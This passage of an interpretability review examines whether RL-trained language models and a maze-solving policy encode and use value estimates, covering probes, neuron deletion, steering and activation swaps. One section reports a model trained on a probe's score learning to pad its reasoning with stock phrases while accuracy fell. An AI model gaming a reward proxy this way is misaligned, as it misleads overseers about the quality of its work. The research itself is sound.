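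Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the selected units may overlap with units that have unusually large activations, and that a probe trained on other responses might select different units. They partly tested the first possibility by deleting units that four existing methods pick out for extreme activations or outsized influence. In layer 2, the most harmful of these deletions cut MATH500 accuracy to 65.8%, while deleting value neurons cut it to 37.0%. This makes large activations a less likely explanation for the damage in that layer, but deleting value neurons did even more damage in layers 3 to 5, where they didn't make this comparison.

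The paper describes its interventions as preliminary and not conclusive causal evidence. It acknowledges an independent, pre-registered replication by Nell Watson but gives no results from it. Replacing each value neuron's activation with its average, or with its activation on a harder question, would be a less disruptive test and provide more evidence about value.

### Models trained with and without a critic

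The deletion results come from a model trained with reinforcement learning that used no critic. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports applying GRPO directly to base models, without supervised fine-tuning first.

Xu and colleagues compared this model with Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero. Featherless, a hosting service, lists PPO as the training method on its page for a model of that name, *RLHFlow/Qwen2.5-7B-PPO-Zero* (2025). The critic may or may not have shared layers with this policy.

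They trained a value probe on the base model, Qwen-2.5-7B, and on two trained models, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, then compared the units selected in each. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one. With 1% of units kept, the overlap was 0.283 between the base model and SimpleRL-Zoo, 0.290 between the base model and PPO-Zero, and 0.236 between the two trained models. Random sets would score 0.005. Each trained model therefore shares about 45% of its selected units with the base model, and the two trained models share 38% with each other.

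This overlap suggests that neither GRPO nor PPO created the value neurons, which agrees with evidence that probes can predict success in models trained only by imitation. It also provides no evidence that training with a critic had a distinct effect. But if the probe favours units with large activations, and further training leaves those units in place, all three models would share them whether or not they encode value.

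It is also unclear which model PPO-Zero started from. Xu and colleagues say that both trained models came from Qwen-2.5-7B, but Featherless lists PPO-Zero's starting model as the mathematics version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), who trained related models, also started from the mathematics version. If PPO-Zero did too, comparing it with the base model mixes the effect of PPO with that of a different starting model. The deletion experiments used only SimpleRL-Zoo, so they can't show whether a policy trained with a critic depends more on these units.

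### Steering an arithmetic model

A student project for a Stanford course reached a different result with a smaller model and a different edit. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on Countdown, a puzzle that requires combining three or four numbers into an equation that reaches a target. They started with a model trained by imitation and then trained it for 100 steps with RLOO, a critic-free method. The share of puzzles it solved on the first attempt rose from 28.6% to 53.5%.

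A linear probe used activations at the token that closes the model's reasoning to predict whether the answer that followed would be correct. On 406 held-out puzzles, its AUROC was 0.904 before training with RLOO, which uses no critic, and 0.980 afterwards. At random tokens within the reasoning, it was 0.562 both before and after training. Critic-free training therefore made the model's success easier to decode, but only at a point where the reasoning had largely settled the answer.

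Yeung and Ramaswamy then steered along the probe's direction at that token in 97 partly written responses and let the model continue each one, with a random direction as the control. At a strength of 1, the added vector was as long as a typical activation.

| Strength | Accuracy, probe direction | Accuracy, random direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | 57.7% | 57.7% |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 63.9% |
| 1 | 59.8% | 57.7% |
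| 2 | 51.5% | 54.6% |

The probe's direction did no better than the random one, and Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that the probe's direction can be read but has no causal effect. With only 97 responses, chance typically moves an accuracy near 58% by about 5 points up or down, so the test could have missed a moderate effect.

The edit was also unlikely to affect accuracy, because the model had already finished reasoning and a higher estimate of success can't correct a wrong equation. An estimate of success would be more useful for deciding whether to keep working. The trained model often gave several answers in one response, so the researchers could have checked whether steering towards "wrong" made it more likely to try again.

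Their records of those repeated answers offer some evidence, without any editing, about whether the model uses this information. In 490 responses, the first answer was correct and the last was wrong. A second probe, fitted to the start of each answer, gave an average estimate of 0.856 at the first answer and 0.154 at the last. In the 2,983 responses whose first and last answers were both correct, the average at the first answer was almost the same, 0.874. The model therefore seems to have abandoned correct answers even when its activations indicated that they were probably correct.

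An outside program that committed to an answer once the probe's estimate passed 0.35, and otherwise took the last one, raised accuracy on responses with several answers from 57.4% to 66.1%. This suggests that the policy wasn't using a readable estimate of success to decide when to stop, although training may have given it little incentive to do so.

### Making the probe's output the reward

In another run, Yeung and Ramaswamy continued training the RLOO model with the probe's estimate as its only reward. The estimate rose to 0.99 over 100 steps, while true accuracy on the training puzzles fell from 57% to 32%. In a second run, starting from the imitation-trained model, the estimate also reached 0.99, and the model learned to fill its reasoning with stock phrases such as "let me analyze this step by step", which had accompanied correct answers in the original model. The probe had evidently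 learned to detect the style of successful responses as well as their correctness.

When the steering experiment was repeated on the first of these models at strength 1, accuracy was 25.3% with the probe's direction and 17.0% with a random one. Steering along another direction that correlated with correctness, but that training had not rewarded, did no better than random. Yeung and Ramaswamy conclude that optimisation had made the probe's direction partly control behaviour.

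That conclusion looks premature. The model scored 23.7% without any edit, so steering along the probe's direction added less than 2 points, and most of the gap between the two directions came from the random one lowering the score. At strength 2, the probe's direction did worse than the random one, scoring 17.5% versus 22.7%.

### What a null result leaves open

Steering can fail even when a policy uses an estimate of return, because the probe may have found a different copy of that estimate. Suppose one unit holds a precise estimate that no later layer uses, and another holds a noisier copy that determines whether the agent quits. A probe trained for accuracy will rely mostly on the precise unit. Steering along the probe's direction will barely change the noisier copy, so the agent will behave as before. Replacing the whole layer's activations with those from another situation would change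 both copies.

Later layers may also recompute the estimate from the input, or the edit may come after the policy has made its decision. In the Countdown experiment, an estimate could have influenced the model throughout its reasoning but had nothing left to affect by the final token.

### Redirecting a maze policy

Edits to game-playing policies can have clear effects. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with PPO to reach cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 corner. When it could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

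Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network had activations that marked where the cheese was. Each channel is a 16 × 16 grid that corresponds to positions in the maze. They then replaced the activations in those channels with activations from a different maze and checked the policy's most probable action at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide. That action changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place swap is a good control because both swaps insert natural activations into the same channels, and the main difference between them is the location of the cheese.

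Mini and colleagues set one activation out of 32,768 to +5.5, and the agent often walked towards the matching place in the maze. The activation was in one of 11 channels that track the cheese, the agent's goal. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. They infer that the network also tracks the cheese in other ways. Such redundancy can hide a policy's use of a quantity when researchers edit only one copy of it.

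A "cheese vector" is the activations in a maze with cheese minus those in the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector from the agent's activations made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Researchers who tried only adding it might have concluded that the policy doesn't use the information.

### A goal's location and its return

These edits show that the policy uses a representation of where the cheese is. Expected return also depends on where the agent is and which walls are in the way. The reward for reaching the cheese was 10, so with a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that heads straight for it has an expected return of 9.5 from five steps away and 6.1 from fifty. A channel that tracks only the cheese's location has the same activations at both distances if the cheese is in the same place. Its activations can also be quite different when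 the returns are equal, because the cheese can be equally far from the agent in either of two opposite corners.

The edits also didn't have the effect that a change in estimated return should have. Activating a point in the grid changed where the agent went, whereas lowering an estimate of return should make the agent less inclined to pursue the same goal, or lead it to prefer another. The CoinRun edits of Hilton and colleagues have the same limitation.

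The choice between the cheese and the corner is closer to a test of return, because the agent has to weigh one destination against another. Mini and colleagues used three distances to predict the agent's choice correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they accounted for the number of steps along the path. But the return from going to the cheese depends on the number of steps, and straight-line distance adds no information about it once that number is known. So the agent's choice seems to follow how near the cheese looks, which could be a crude proxy for return but isn't an accurate estimate of it.

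The same network could support a more direct test. Researchers could find pairs of mazes where the agent and the cheese are in the same places but the path between them differs in length, then swap activations between the mazes in layers after the one that locates the cheese. If the policy estimates return and uses it, activations from the maze with the longer path should make the agent more likely to choose the corner. The walls would need to be placed so that the best first move towards the cheese is the same in both mazes, to rule out that the swap only copied a direction to walk in.
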